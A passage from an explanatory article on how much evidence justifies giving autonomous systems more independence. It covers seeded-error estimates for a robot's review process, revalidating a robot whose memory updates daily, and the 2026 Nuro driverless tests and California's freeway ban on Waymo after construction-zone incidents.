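| Seeded mistakes found | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Estimated real mistakes | 40 / 0.80 = 50 | 15 / 0.30 = 50 |

The estimated number of mistakes hasn't changed, although the robot appears to have improved greatly. The August estimate is rough, because finding 6 of the 20 seeded mistakes is compatible with a detection rate between about 15 and 52 per cent, which means there could be anywhere from 29 to 103 real mistakes. The calculation also assumes that seeded mistakes are as easy to spot as real ones. If the seeded mistakes involve rooms that obviously don't exist, the reviewer will seem more careful than they are.

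### When old evidence no longer applies

An approval depends on the memory the robot had during the review. In the system by Lee and colleagues, a VLM rewrites the robot's memory at the end of each day, using that day's video and any user feedback. Five good days are therefore evidence about five slightly different systems, and the robot starts the sixth with an untested memory.

The person's habits can change too. The researchers had the user switch from a cereal breakfast to a routine that included taking vitamins. The robot's old memory no longer fitted, but the robot recovered after one update. The first day after such a change is the riskiest, and the robot's good results from the old routine do not predict that risk.

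A robot that learns daily could never be approved if every change meant discarding all the evidence, so the hospital could run a large set of saved instructions through the old and new memories without moving the robot. If the room and the decision path stay the same, the earlier judgement probably still applies, provided the building hasn't changed. If either differs, somebody has to judge the new choice. The set should include instructions that seem unrelated to the new entry, since an added association can compete with existing ones. After retraining a learned policy, the hospital should test more widely, because changing the weights can affect any action.

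### Vehicles that gained or lost independence

On 24 November 2026, Nuro, which develops self-driving software, removed the safety drivers from some test cars on public roads near San Francisco. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nuro had tested the cars with a person in the driver's seat since December 2025. It had also run driverless tests on a closed course and in simulation, and had received a state permit in May. *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that employees will ride first and that the public launch should follow in early 2027. This gradual approach is sensible, but outsiders can't tell from it what error rate Nuro required at each stage.

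California reduced Waymo's independence in the same month, when its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo began driverless freeway service in the state in November 2025 and paused it in May 2026, partly because cars had driven into construction zones. Service resumed in July after a recall. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three cars entered a closed section of freeway on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic.

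The ban reversed a permission for only one set of conditions, since Waymo may still operate on other streets. It also shows why an overall average isn't enough. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports the newspaper's own finding that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. That rate could fall even if a fault kept recurring in construction zones, because they make up a small part of the distance driven.

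The DMV based the ban on incidents, and it's unclear whether decision records played any part, but they could matter more in lifting it. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company had already made corrections after similar incidents in May, so another software update is weak evidence by itself. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo announced a further recall later in November, covering closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic.

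The strength of the evidence on construction zones depends on how many different ones the cars have handled, not how many miles they have driven. If they handled 30 without a mistake, the true failure rate could still be almost 10 per cent. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, which lets it collect data on construction zones while a person can still take over. The record of each takeover should include what the software was about to do. Otherwise, nobody will know whether the specialist prevented a mistake or interrupted a correct manoeuvre.
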